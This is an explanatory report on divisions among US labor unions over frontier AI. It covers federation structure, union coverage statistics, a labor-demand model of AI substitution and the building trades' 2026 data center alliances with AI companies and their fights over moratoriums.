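# How Unions Divide over Frontier AI, and What That Means for Safety Rules

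## Unions, frontier AI and three kinds of rules

Unions in the United States disagree about artificial intelligence. Electricians and plumbers earn wages from building data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and their unions want more of them. Truck drivers, office staff and actors worry that AI may do their jobs. "There is no single voice for labor," Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at a Cornell University center in Buffalo, said in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). The disagreement also matters outside the workplace because legislators are now writing laws on the most capable AI systems, and few organizations outside the technology industry can match the unions for members, money and lobbyists.

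### Locals, national unions and federations

A union's main work is collective bargaining, in which it negotiates one contract with an employer for a whole group of workers, the bargaining unit. The contract binds both sides until it expires. Federal law requires private employers to bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment once their workers have chosen a union. McNicholas, Poydock and Shierholz (2026), in *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, note that both sides must bargain in good faith but need not reach an agreement, and that most new unions fail to win a first contract within a year. They write for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions. Nobody can force a worker to join the union, but the contract covers everyone in the unit, members or not.

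Union contracts already set some limits on AI. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to its president, Jon Schleuss, in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Politico reporters took management to arbitration over inaccurate AI tools that the newsroom had introduced without the union's permission, and management dismantled the tools. At ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, the contract requires managers to notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools.

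Those are real controls, but each binds a single employer, usually a customer of the AI companies. A newspaper cannot promise its reporters anything about how OpenAI tests its next model. To influence that testing, a union has to work through politics, and unions do much of their political work through federations.

An electrician in Oregon belongs to a local union, which handles contracts and grievances in its area. The local is a branch of a national union, here the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which has its own president, budget and policies. Locals of many unions also join a state federation, which lobbies the state legislature. The national unions join the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, formed by a merger in 1955. According to the Delaware AFL-CIO, delegates set the national federation's broad policy at a convention every four years, and an executive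 council governs between conventions. The AFL-CIO has 51 state federations, including one in Puerto Rico, and more than 500 local councils below the national level.

The AFL-CIO has much more authority over its state federations than over the national unions. Its rules for state federations (AFL-CIO, 2022) require them to "conform their activities on national affairs to the policies of the AFL-CIO". They can promote or oppose bills in their own states, and a local's voting strength at their conventions rises with the number of members it pays dues for. The AFL-CIO's constitution, reprinted in its *Proposed Resolutions and Constitutional Amendments* (2017), describes the national unions as "affiliated with, but ... not subordinate to" the federation. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, can hold a state federation to national policy but not a national union such as the IBEW, so when affiliates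 disagree about AI she has to rely mostly on persuasion.

At its June 2026 convention, the AFL-CIO had 65 member unions, up from 57 when Shuler's current team took office in 2022, and nearly 15 million members, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO's 30th Constitutional Convention kicked off in Minneapolis*. The biggest gain was the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose roughly two million members work in health care, cleaning and public services. The SEIU and the Teamsters had left together in 2005, taking a quarter of the federation's members with them (NPR, 2005). The SEIU rejoined in January 2025, after its executive board and the AFL-CIO's both approved the move unanimously (Boak, 2025).

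As of December 2026, the Teamsters have not rejoined the AFL-CIO. They represent 1.3 million people in the United States and Canada, many of them drivers and warehouse workers, and are one of the two large unions outside the AFL-CIO that matter most to this subject. The other is the National Education Association (NEA), which has more than 3 million members in public education, according to *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025). The smaller American Federation of Teachers, with 1.8 million members, belongs to the AFL-CIO, so only one of the country's two national teachers' unions has a vote there. The Carpenters are also outside the AFL-CIO, and a Department of Labor list with entries from 2025 marks them "Ind", for independent.

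The boundary between AFL-CIO unions and outside unions is less firm in the states. "Solidarity Charters" let state federations admit locals whose national union stays out of the AFL-CIO. The Oregon Labor Federation (2026) announced that Oregon's largest Teamsters local and the statewide Teamsters council had joined the state's federation in September 2026. A Teamsters local can therefore help decide a state federation's position on an AI bill while the national union takes its own position in Washington.

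### Who has a union and who does not

The official count of union members comes from a household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) puts membership in 2025 at 14.7 million, or 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers. Unions represented 16.5 million workers, or 11.2 percent, because their contracts also cover 1.8 million people who have not joined. In 1983, the first year with comparable data, the membership rate was 20.1 percent.

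The AFL-CIO's "nearly 15 million" must be a broader count, because the survey puts union membership for the whole country at 14.7 million, including the NEA and the Teamsters. An older total on the Delaware federation's site appears to include 3.2 million members of Working America, an AFL-CIO affiliate for people without a union at their job, and national unions may also count retirees or Canadians. The survey is the better guide to how many workers have a contract, and the federation's figure is the better guide to how many people it can try to reach at election time.

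Coverage varies enormously by type of work. These are the Bureau's 2025 figures for some of the groups that AI affects most directly:

| Group | Workers | Workers with union representation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 146.7 million | 16.5 million | 11.2% |
| Public sector | 22.1 million | 8.0 million | 36.4% |
| Private sector | 124.6 million | 8.4 million | 6.8% |
| Education, training and library occupations | 9.4 million | 3.4 million | 35.9% |
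| Transportation and material moving occupations | 11.1 million | 1.6 million | 14.1% |
| Construction industry | 9.0 million | 1.1 million | 12.0% |
| Office and administrative support occupations | 15.8 million | 1.6 million | 9.9% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 6.5 million | 285,000 | 4.4% |
| Finance industry | 4.7 million | 54,000 | 1.1% |

In construction, 11.1 percent of workers are union members and 12.0 percent have union representation. Those figures include house-building, so they are a poor guide to unionization on data center projects. The survey also has no data for October 2025, when the government shutdown stopped collection, so the 2025 figures are an average of eleven months. McNicholas and colleagues removed October from the 2024 figures as well and found that representation rose by 439,000 workers, close to the published 463,000, so the missing month probably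 has little effect on the headline numbers. It is a bigger concern for small groups.

Teachers and other public employees have a lot of influence in the labor movement, while bank staff and programmers have very little. Some of the office workers most exposed to AI have no union.

Most of the people who build the most advanced AI don't belong to unions either. The Bureau publishes no figure for AI companies. The nearest categories are probably computer occupations, at 4.4 percent, and professional and technical services, at 2.0 percent, though both include many people who don't work on AI research. Sean Fern, a software engineer and union member, described to Axios a "large groundswell" of tech workers organizing as layoffs spread. The official data did not show one by 2025: representation in computer occupations went from 4.7 percent in 2024 to 4.4 percent, a change small enough to be noise.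 A miners' union has members underground who can tell when a roof is unsafe, but no American union has a comparable share of the workforce at the companies that train the leading AI models. What unions know about those models comes mostly from using them or losing work to them.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be cheap and ordinary. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese developers' downloadable models some months behind. The leading companies keep still stronger systems in-house. Besides answering questions, frontier models work as agents that carry out long chains of steps on a computer, and they can finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

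Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they cover only a handful of companies. Laws of this type are meant to prevent large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer networks, or escaping its developer's control.

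Most of the AI that workers meet on the job is nothing like frontier AI. Software that scores warehouse staff by their speed, or infers whether a call-center agent sounds cheerful, can be quite simple, but it can still lead to someone losing their job.

### Frontier safety rules, workplace AI rules and buildout rules

Frontier safety rules govern how companies develop, test, secure and report on the most capable models. California's SB 53 is the clearest American example. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and the California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as a way to support innovation while reducing risk. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns, though hardly any of them have a union to support them.

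Workplace AI rules govern what an employer may do with AI, however advanced the software is. Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", a year and a day after SB 53. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) lists three companion laws. SB 951 makes employers disclose when AI is wholly or substantially the cause of a mass layoff, in the advance notice that California already requires. The other two restrict emotion-reading surveillance and technological monitoring in workplace bathrooms. The state's union federation sponsored SB 947 and SB 951, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both, citing compliance costs and possible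 penalties. SB 947 passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to Sen. McNerney's office.

Buildout rules decide whether, where and on what terms companies may build data centers and the power supply they need. The bluntest is the moratorium, a temporary ban on permits or construction. The city council of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed data center. Other rules set who pays for new power lines, how much water a site may draw, or what wages the builder must pay.

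People on all sides call the first two kinds "AI safety", which makes it easy to misread what a union has endorsed. In the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, Shuler and five state federation leaders called for "AI Safety Guardrails", by which they meant protection for workers' jobs, rights and freedoms. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* that, in the same week Newsom signed the workplace laws, President Trump said AI executives visiting the White House had made a "morally binding" agreement on AI safety. Polls and press releases about "AI safety" or "AI guardrails" are weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules until one checks which rules they mean. Lauren McFerran, who leads the AFL-CIO's technology institute, told Axios that it backs the AI Civil Rights Act, the No Fakes Act and two bills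 aimed at employers, the Stop Spying Bosses Act and the No Robot Bosses Act. All four are federal bills about how people use AI on workers, performers and the public, and none is mainly about how a company trains or tests a frontier model.

The IBEW shows how one union can support one kind of rule and oppose another. Its president, Kenneth Cooper, wrote in 2025 that AI, together with electrification and clean energy, had created "a historic opportunity to grow" the union. By October 2026 the IBEW and the plumbers' union had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight data center moratoriums, Bomey reports. Yet the IBEW also belongs to the AFL-CIO, which is asking state legislatures to limit AI surveillance of workers. These positions are compatible because a moratorium takes away jobs electricians were about to start, while a ban on dismissal by software protects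 them from a contractor's scheduling program without taking away any work.

How frontier safety rules would affect such a union depends on what they require. If OpenAI had to report dangerous incidents to the state, no building site would close, so an electricians' union could support that rule with little risk to its members' jobs. A law that paused the training of larger models would be harder to support, because companies would have less reason to order new data centers.

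## Why unions want different things from AI

A union's view of AI starts with its members' jobs, and cheaper AI can reduce or increase the number of those jobs. When AI gets cheaper, an employer has a reason to use it in place of people, which economists call the substitution effect. The employer's costs also fall, so it can cut its prices, sell more and hire people to produce the extra output. Economists call this the scale effect.

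### When cheaper AI adds jobs and when it removes them

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, combines the two effects in one formula. In words, with all changes in percent:

> change in employment = technology's cost share × (ease of substitution − product demand elasticity) × change in the technology's price

The cost share is the part of the employer's costs that goes to the technology, so it is 0.4 if a firm spends $40 of every $100 on AI and the rest on staff. Ease of substitution measures how far the employer shifts toward the technology as it gets cheaper. At a value of 2, a 1% fall in the technology's price relative to wages raises the amount of technology per worker by 2%. At a value of 0, the employer keeps the same mix whatever the price. Product demand elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the product's price falls 1%.

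If the price of AI falls 10% at a firm where AI makes up 40% of costs, total costs fall 4%. If competition forces the firm to pass on the saving, its prices also fall 4%, and sales rise by 4% times the product demand elasticity. Employment would rise by the same percentage if the firm kept working in the same way. But the firm also uses more AI per worker, which reduces employment at any given level of output by 4% times the ease of substitution. Because both effects are multiplied by the same 4%, jobs grow when product demand elasticity is larger than ease of substitution and shrink when it is smaller. The larger AI's share of costs, the larger the change in either direction. Böhm (2025) explains in *Comparative Statics of the Demand of Labour* that a change in a technology's price can't move labor demand much if the technology is a very small part of costs.

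Suppose the firm translates documents. The ease of substitution is 0.5, because clients still want a person to check the text, and the elasticity of product demand is 1.5, because cheap translation brings in new customers. A 10% fall in the price of AI adds 6% to employment through extra sales and takes away 2% through substitution, so the staff grows by about 4%.

Now suppose the firm runs a call center with the same cost share. Ease of substitution is 2, because software can handle most calls alone, and product demand elasticity is 0.5, because people won't call much more often when calls are cheaper to answer. Extra sales add 2% to employment and substitution removes 8%, so the staff shrinks by about 6%. AI can do part of the work in both places, but it complements the translators and substitutes for the call center workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies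 the same reasoning to whole occupations under the name "Jevons paradox", after a nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise its total consumption.

These numbers are invented but plausible. The textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* reports on 32 studies of how employers substitute for labor when wages rise. With output held constant, a 1% wage rise typically cut employment by 0.15% to 0.75%. If the technology share is 0.4, that range implies an ease of substitution of about 0.4 to 1.9. But the studies predate AI agents that can do most of a job, and the ease of substitution for those agents could be much higher.

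Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated something close to that extreme, with AI systems applying for the same vacancies as 300 human workers. With AI at 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when product demand elasticity was 1.5, by 4.1 points when it was 2, and by only 0.3 points when it was 8. The parameters are stylized, so these are not forecasts. Like the formula, the simulation implies that workers whom AI can easily replace keep their jobs only if customers respond strongly to lower prices.

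Employers also buy AI that makes each worker faster, such as a coding assistant. *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) models this case. If every worker produces 10% more, the employer needs roughly 10% fewer of them for the old output. At a fixed wage, jobs grow only if a 1% fall in the cost of work leads employers to want more than 1% more of it. That is likelier at one company than across an industry, because a company that adopts a tool early can take customers from its rivals. The paper cites eight industry-level estimates of this increase, six of them below 0.5%. A local union at an early adopter may therefore want a tool that worries its national union.

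Hamermesh's formula describes the long run in a single firm or industry, with wages fixed. For a whole economy at full employment, he treats output as constant, which removes the scale effect. The formula therefore can't show whether AI will raise or lower total employment, which makes it less useful to finance ministers than to unions.

### Why construction workers are a separate case

The formula covers people who work alongside a technology, not the construction workers who build it. A data center is a capital good, meaning equipment that other employers use to produce something else, so builders' jobs depend on how many data centers those employers want.

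In the two invented cases, Hamermesh's companion formula for how the use of an input responds to its own price gives a 9% rise in AI use at the translation firm and a 14% rise at the call center. The rise is bigger at the call center because the firm is buying AI to do work it used to pay staff for. An electrician wiring data centers has work either way, and may have more of it when AI replaces people. "One loses, the other might gain," Wheaton, the Cornell labor studies director, told Bomey.

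Construction workers gain from investment in AI, not from cheaper AI as such. If AI gets cheaper because each data center does more computing, the same amount of AI needs fewer buildings. Construction work also comes from adding capacity, so it can run out even if people keep using AI as heavily as before. Construction workers can also be replaced by substitutes such as factory-made wall sections, and the ordinary formula applies to those.

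Writers, actors and musicians also supply something AI companies need, because models learn from their work. But while an electrician gets paid before the data center opens, a writer whose books a company used without a license gets no payment and has to compete with the product. Payment for training data would give creators some stake in AI's growth, though probably a smaller one than a builder has.

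### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares two equilibria and leaves out the years between them. In Fofanah's main simulation, unemployment was 8.3 percentage points higher in the period when AI arrived and 4.5 points higher at the end. A truck driver three years from retirement gets nothing from jobs that a larger freight industry may offer in 2040, and a union contract usually lasts only a few years.

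It also doesn't distinguish current members from people an employer hasn't hired yet. A 2023 journal article, *Unions and Automation Risk*, used workplace-level records to show that automation can increase hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, and that unions cancel out the increase, probably because they protect the members whom automation hurts. But when Fofanah made firing too expensive for any firm, AI still reduced human employment by 5.0 jobs, compared with 12.2 when firing was allowed, because it filled vacancies that people would otherwise have filled. A no-layoff clause can therefore protect every current member and still leave the union smaller in ten years.

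Unions depend on dues, so it matters to them which jobs AI removes and which it creates. If cheaper AI removed 100 unionized claims clerks and added 150 programmers, employment would rise but the union would probably shrink, since few programmers are unionized. Anelli's study of robots and unions in western Europe found no clear evidence that union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, fell systematically within the more exposed industries. That is mildly reassuring for unions, but a union that keeps the same share of a shrinking workforce can still lose income.

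Unions also try to change the numbers in the formula. *Labor Demand Elasticities* cites railroad contracts that set a minimum crew for each locomotive and a New York State rule that every public swimming pool must have a lifeguard. Both make it harder to replace people. A law that requires a "safety operator" in a self-driving truck, or a human to confirm a dismissal, does the same. Such limits tend to weaken over time because railroads can run longer trains and cities can build fewer, larger pools.

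Some disputes are over who will run the new machines. Peitchinis (1983), in *The Attitude of Trade Unions Towards Technological Changes*, describes how a British printers' union agreed to computerized equipment at *The Times* of London on condition that only its members would operate it. Unions whose members share one skill have the most trouble compromising, because even a generous deal for displaced members can end the union. For this reason, railway firemen, whose job had been to feed the engine's fire, fought to stay on diesel locomotives.

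Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, traces this difference to elections inside the union. Leaders who want to stay in office do what the median member wants. In a union with many occupations, automating one job threatens some members and may help the others by making their employer more profitable. If the leader fights and loses, the displaced members are gone by the next election, and the remaining voters never wanted the fight. In a union with one occupation, automation threatens everyone, so the leader can safely resist. Parker counts the building trades among the one-occupation unions. Their support for data centers is consistent with the theory, because AI is not yet automating much of their work. Their response to a robot that can do wiring would be a better test.

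Union members also have interests outside work. A plumber may pay more for electricity because of a data center they helped build. A warehouse worker may have children who talk to chatbots and may rely on a hospital that hackers could shut down. These interests are common to every union, so they divide the labor movement much less than jobs do. But unions can easily neglect them, because members share them with everyone else in the country and elected their leaders to look after their jobs. Frontier safety rules appeal mostly to interests like these.

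### How unions respond to new technology

Outright opposition is less common than the news suggests. In 1960 Sumner Slichter, James Healy and Robert Livernash sorted unions' responses to new technology into five types, and in 1979 Doris McLaughlin measured how often each occurred in the United States. Peitchinis gives both the definitions and the shares:

| Response | What the union does | Share of unions, 1979 |
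|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Urges the employer to adopt new methods and stay competitive | 2.7% |
| Willing acceptance | Does not oppose the technology | 48.9% |
| Adjustment | Accepts the technology and bargains to cushion members from its effects | 23.9% |
| Competition | Tries to keep the old methods viable, for example by accepting wage cuts or dropping work rules | 0% |
| Opposition | Stops work, or refuses to let members use the technology | 24.5% |

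McLaughlin recorded unions' initial reactions, and opposition usually gave way later to acceptance or adjustment. A 1984 survey of 775 British workplaces, cited by Dowrick and Spencer, had similar results, with 6% of union representatives strongly resisting technical change, 27% resisting slightly and the rest in favor. Unions' reactions also depend on the type of technology. *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (2021) uses data from Britain and Norway to argue that unions prefer innovations that give the employer something new to sell over innovations that save labor.

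The five types describe how unions deal with an employer, but they also fit politics fairly well. Campaigning against data center moratoriums is encouragement. Asking for advance notice, retraining and human review of decisions is adjustment, and demanding a ban is opposition. However, these surveys took place decades before software could do most of an office job, so opposition to AI may be more common and last longer.

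### Predicted positions on the three kinds of rules

Nobody buys the work of teachers and public employees at a market price. Legislators set the budget, and the number of pupils does not rise when lessons get cheaper, so product demand elasticity is close to zero. Their jobs therefore depend almost entirely on ease of substitution, which is low for a teacher with 25 seven-year-olds and higher for a clerk who processes benefit claims. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that households want more health care as they get richer, which is not true of cars or fridges, so health care has better prospects.

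We would expect unions to take these positions if they put members' jobs first and other pressures only adjusted their stance. "Replaceable workers" are those for whom AI is a close substitute, such as drivers and call center staff.

| Group | Frontier safety rules | Workplace AI rules | Buildout rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Accept testing and reporting; oppose a pause that would cut data center orders | Support, at low priority | Oppose moratoriums; want wage and hiring conditions on projects |
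| Creators | Mild support | Strong support, especially for consent and pay when companies make digital copies of a performer's voice or face | Little interest |
| Teachers | Mild support, mainly out of concern for children | Support for training and for teachers' control over classroom tools | Divided between local tax revenue and higher power bills |
| Public employees | Mild support | Strong support for human decisions and limits on replacement | Divided, for the same reasons as teachers |
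| Replaceable workers | Support, including for a pause if it would slow the tools that replace them | Strongest support, including for rules that keep a person in the job | Mild support for limits |

The clearest evidence against these predictions would be a building trades union that backed a moratorium while its members had construction jobs waiting. A union of replaceable workers that did not push for workplace AI rules would be nearly as clear. If teachers or public employees made a pause in frontier AI a priority, even though it was unlikely to save their own jobs, then members' lives outside work or leaders' convictions would have to matter more than they do in the table. Lobbying, spending and refused endorsements are much better evidence than convention resolutions, which unions can pass with very little sacrifice.

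Peitchinis offers a rival explanation. Among the Canadian unions that answered his survey, attitudes toward technical change followed the general state of employment in the industry. Unions in growing industries were positive about even major changes, while unions in shrinking industries were negative about even small ones. If two unions whose members face the same AI tools take opposite positions because only one of their industries is hiring, his account explains the split better than the formula does.

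## Construction unions and the data center boom

Electricians and pipefitters gain from AI when companies commission data centers, and in 2026 their unions made a series of deals with those companies. The main negotiator was North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions. The companies needed skilled workers quickly, and they needed allies because data centers had become unpopular in many of the places where they wanted to build.

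### Why construction unions need a steady flow of projects

A union electrician may work for dozens of contractors over a career. When a job ends, the electrician signs a list at the local union's hiring hall. Contractors who need workers call the hall, which sends people from the list. Contractors typically pay into the members' health, pension and training funds for every hour of work. An idle member therefore loses benefits as well as wages, and the local has less to spend on training.

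Apprentices need projects even more. They usually take three to five years to qualify and learn mostly on building sites, alongside experienced workers, so a local without work can't train them. Levy (2026) reported in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania, whose members had watched power plants shut down, recruited no apprentices for four years. By May 2026 it was assembling a class of more than 200, because data centers need so much electricity that companies had started building power plants again.

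A project labor agreement sets the rules on pay, hiring and disputes for every contractor on a site, including non-union firms, before construction starts. Unions usually get hiring through their halls and hourly payments into their funds, and in return promise not to strike until the project ends. The owner also gets one set of rules for a dozen or more trades whose separate contracts might expire at different times. A strike by one trade can stop all the others, and a data center earns nothing until it opens, so a company in a hurry may decide that union wages are worth paying.

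### The 2026 deals

NABTU and OpenAI announced the first deal on March 11. It was a memorandum of understanding, a statement of shared aims that usually isn't legally binding. The aims that NABTU (2026) listed include training and labor standards, but also "policy development" and "project entitlement", meaning the approvals a developer needs before it can build. In Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explained the company's interest in the deal. OpenAI wanted data centers drawing 10 gigawatts of power by 2030, which he said would take 20% more tradespeople than exist today.

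NABTU's unions wanted work from OpenAI, whose contribution to their training is tiny next to what they and their contractors already spend. OpenAI committed $1.5 million over five years, or $300,000 a year, to NABTU's training and recruitment program. By NABTU's count, its unions and their contractors spend about $2.5 billion a year on training, though the figure in its announcements that year ranged from almost $2 billion to more than $3 billion.

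On April 20, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) announced a labor agreement for the Barn, a data center campus in Saline Township, Michigan, that is part of OpenAI's Stargate program. In *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026), NABTU expected the site to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices. Oracle (2026), which will use the campus with OpenAI, described the contract as a project labor agreement under the National Maintenance Agreement, a standing national contract that construction unions have mostly used for upkeep at industrial plants. It covers all 14 NABTU unions. By June 1, more than 700 union members had worked over 300,000 hours at the site. Bruce Beal, the president of the developer's parent company, called Michigan's union workforce a "huge factor" in the choice of site, though executives often make such statements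 in joint press releases.

The other deals were looser. In April, Microsoft and NABTU agreed to offer construction workers free courses in using AI, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*. In August, the investment firm BlackRock signed a memorandum that gives NABTU an early view of the projects that the AI Infrastructure Partnership plans to finance (BlackRock, 2026). Early notice is useful to unions because an apprentice who starts this year won't qualify until about 2030.

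Meta signed its own memorandum the following week. NABTU's local unions will adapt their training to data center work, and NABTU president Sean McGarvey told Fox Business that members could go to Meta projects anywhere in the country as needed (*Meta taps skilled trades workers to power America's AI infrastructure boom*). *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (*Washington Examiner*, 2026) reports that Meta committed to treating construction as a long-term partnership with organized labor, but it mentions no guaranteed share of the work.

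Meta has another source of workers. In June it had put $115 million into the first year of a training academy that guarantees every graduate a job, according to *America's Workforce Academy* (2026). One of the academy's partners is the Associated Builders and Contractors, an association of mostly non-union construction firms. Google's $50 million for training, announced in *Growing the next generation of American workers*, similarly supports four trade and contractor associations as well as 14 unions. So the unions have a strong claim on this work while skilled workers are scarce, but the companies are paying to train more of them.

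### How much of the work is union work

Data center construction rose more than 34% between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026). Dollar totals are easier to misread than growth rates because the federal government normally reports a month's construction spending at an annual rate, about twelve times what builders spent that month.

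Work hours better show what the boom means to a local union. The IBEW counts 850,000 work hours a month in 2026 at the Tahoe Reno Industrial Center in Nevada, where Google and others are building data centers. That is about as many as in all of 2022, according to Reuters' *Nevada unions, politicians caught between AI job creation and destruction* (2026), and enough work for about 4,900 people at 40 hours a week. Officials told Levy they estimated that data centers account for at least 40% of union members' construction hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half the hours of IBEW Local 26, which covers the Washington, D.C., area.

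National membership growth has been less dramatic. NABTU had a net gain of 47,198 members in 2025 and nearly 100,000 over 2023 and 2024 combined, so it grew no faster in 2025 than in the previous two years, even though data center work was booming. More than 88,000 people started apprenticeships in 2025, a record. Besides data centers, McGarvey credits power plants and Biden-era subsidies for factories and the electricity grid, and he has since complained of cancelled projects and withheld federal funds. Data centers may have made up for work the unions were losing elsewhere.

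Nobody knows exactly how much data center work goes to union members. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that an internal survey had found its members on more than 90% of US data center projects. The Associated General Contractors, a builders' association, thinks the workforce probably resembles that of commercial construction, which is about one-third union. Both could be right, because a project with thirty union pipefitters and a thousand non-union workers counts toward McManus's 90% but adds little to the contractors' one-third. The one-third figure is more relevant to jobs, but it is an inference from a survey, not a count of workers on data center sites.

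Data centers need far fewer workers to run than to build. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) lists 2,500 construction jobs and 450 permanent on-site jobs at the Barn. ITPro's *Meta is launching a trades academy to bolster AI infrastructure build-outs* cites a Reuters figure that one Meta project needs 1,800 workers to build and 100 to run. McGarvey replies that scores of people, and possibly hundreds, will maintain and upgrade each data center for as long as it runs. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's construction unions, told Plautz that "the construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," in response to legislators who had dismissed the work as temporary.

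I think Shedlock's answer is the better one for any trade that moves from site to site, but it holds only if there is a next job. If new data center projects around Washington fell by half, Local 26 would lose about a quarter of its hours. NABTU has other customers, and at its April conference it also announced an agreement on a nuclear project in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But some of the other work would shrink too, because data centers are a large part of the reason companies are building power plants.

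### What the unions do in politics

Data center companies are unpopular locally, but union members often live near the sites. McGarvey told Axios that support from respected people who have lived in a community for generations "goes a long way". Levy found that at some council meetings, only union representatives speak in favor of a project. At a January meeting in Hobart, Indiana, about an Amazon data center, Chuck Curry of the ironworkers thanked the council for being "the adults in the room". In Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row with signs that read "vote yes for union jobs", and a resident complained that the members had bullied people on the way in. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's construction unions, advises towns to ask the companies for changes to the plans, or for millions of dollars for schools, before refusing a project.

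Unions matter more in state legislatures. By June 2026, lawmakers had introduced more than 300 bills to restrain data centers, and 11 states had bills to ban new ones, Plautz reported. The clearest case of union influence is Colorado, where Senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, proposed clean energy requirements and other limits. Kipp added tax breaks for some projects to win over the unions, but a labor coalition still opposed the bill, arguing that it would make Colorado the hardest state to build in and push projects into Wyoming. Kipp withdrew it in May and said it could never have passed without labor's support.

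Unions in Maine supported a bill to study possible restrictions on data centers, but withdrew their support after lawmakers added a temporary ban on new ones. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill. The unions' change of mind may have made the veto easier, though the order of events doesn't prove it. In Illinois, unions fought a proposal to make data centers supply their own energy, and in Virginia they defended the industry's sales tax exemption.

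But the building trades do support some rules on the buildout. NABTU endorsed a federal bill by Senator Chris Van Hollen, who consulted union leaders while drafting it. The bill would encourage data centers to provide their own power, cover the extra costs they cause and meet labor standards. New Jersey legislators quickly advanced a bill that ties tax breaks to wage or labor conditions after the regional carpenters' union lobbied for it. In California, the local IBEW backs a bill that would speed up permits for data centers that meet environmental and labor standards. Unions usually seem to want labor conditions in return for their support, though the sponsor of the Colorado bill made an offer and still lost.

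The companies and unions made this cooperation permanent in September. The IBEW and the unions for plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators joined OpenAI and Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026). Its launch release called it the first nationwide coalition of labor and business of its kind. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the other company backers are the investment firm SoftBank and QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns.

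The Alliance plans to work with officials on data center standards in 2027, and hopes they will drop moratoriums in return. It is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, where the unions' job is to get their members to lobby. In its own Ohio poll, 67% of people viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Opinion reversed when the pollsters added promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, but respondents could assume that companies would keep them.

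### New York, Nevada and the November votes

Unions have not been able to stop every restriction. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a halt to new permits until the state has formal rules for "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind. Contractors protested the order, reportedly the first of its kind in the nation (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first*). New York is one of the most heavily unionized states. In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, where unions are weak, also halted approvals. He had promoted data centers before the public turned against them.

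The Nevada Teamsters represent 30,000 workers in construction, transportation and hospitality, and some of them want to stop or slow the data center construction that others depend on. Reuters found members in Las Vegas with reason to worry about automation. Robots were replacing casino bartenders, driverless taxis were competing with drivers and valets, and the casino company MGM had laid off about 200 call center workers in 2025, according to Ross Kinson, the Teamsters' political director in the state. The consulting firm RCG Economics estimates that automation could put up to 92,000 hospitality jobs in southern Nevada at risk by 2035, about a third of the total.

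Kinson's organization began looking for a common position in April and interviewed more than 180 candidates before the November election. Candidates were unlikely to win its backing if they opposed strong worker protections or wanted an outright ban on new data centers. This compromise gives the hospitality members workplace AI rules and the construction members their projects, but it does not include the halt to construction that some members wanted. Across the state's labor movement, some unions want more data centers and others want a moratorium, but *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (Reynolds, 2026) found no major rupture by October.

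In the November elections, CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centers in some way, and Bloomberg found that only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) gives the same result. Voters were worried about electricity costs and wanted local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger over pollution.

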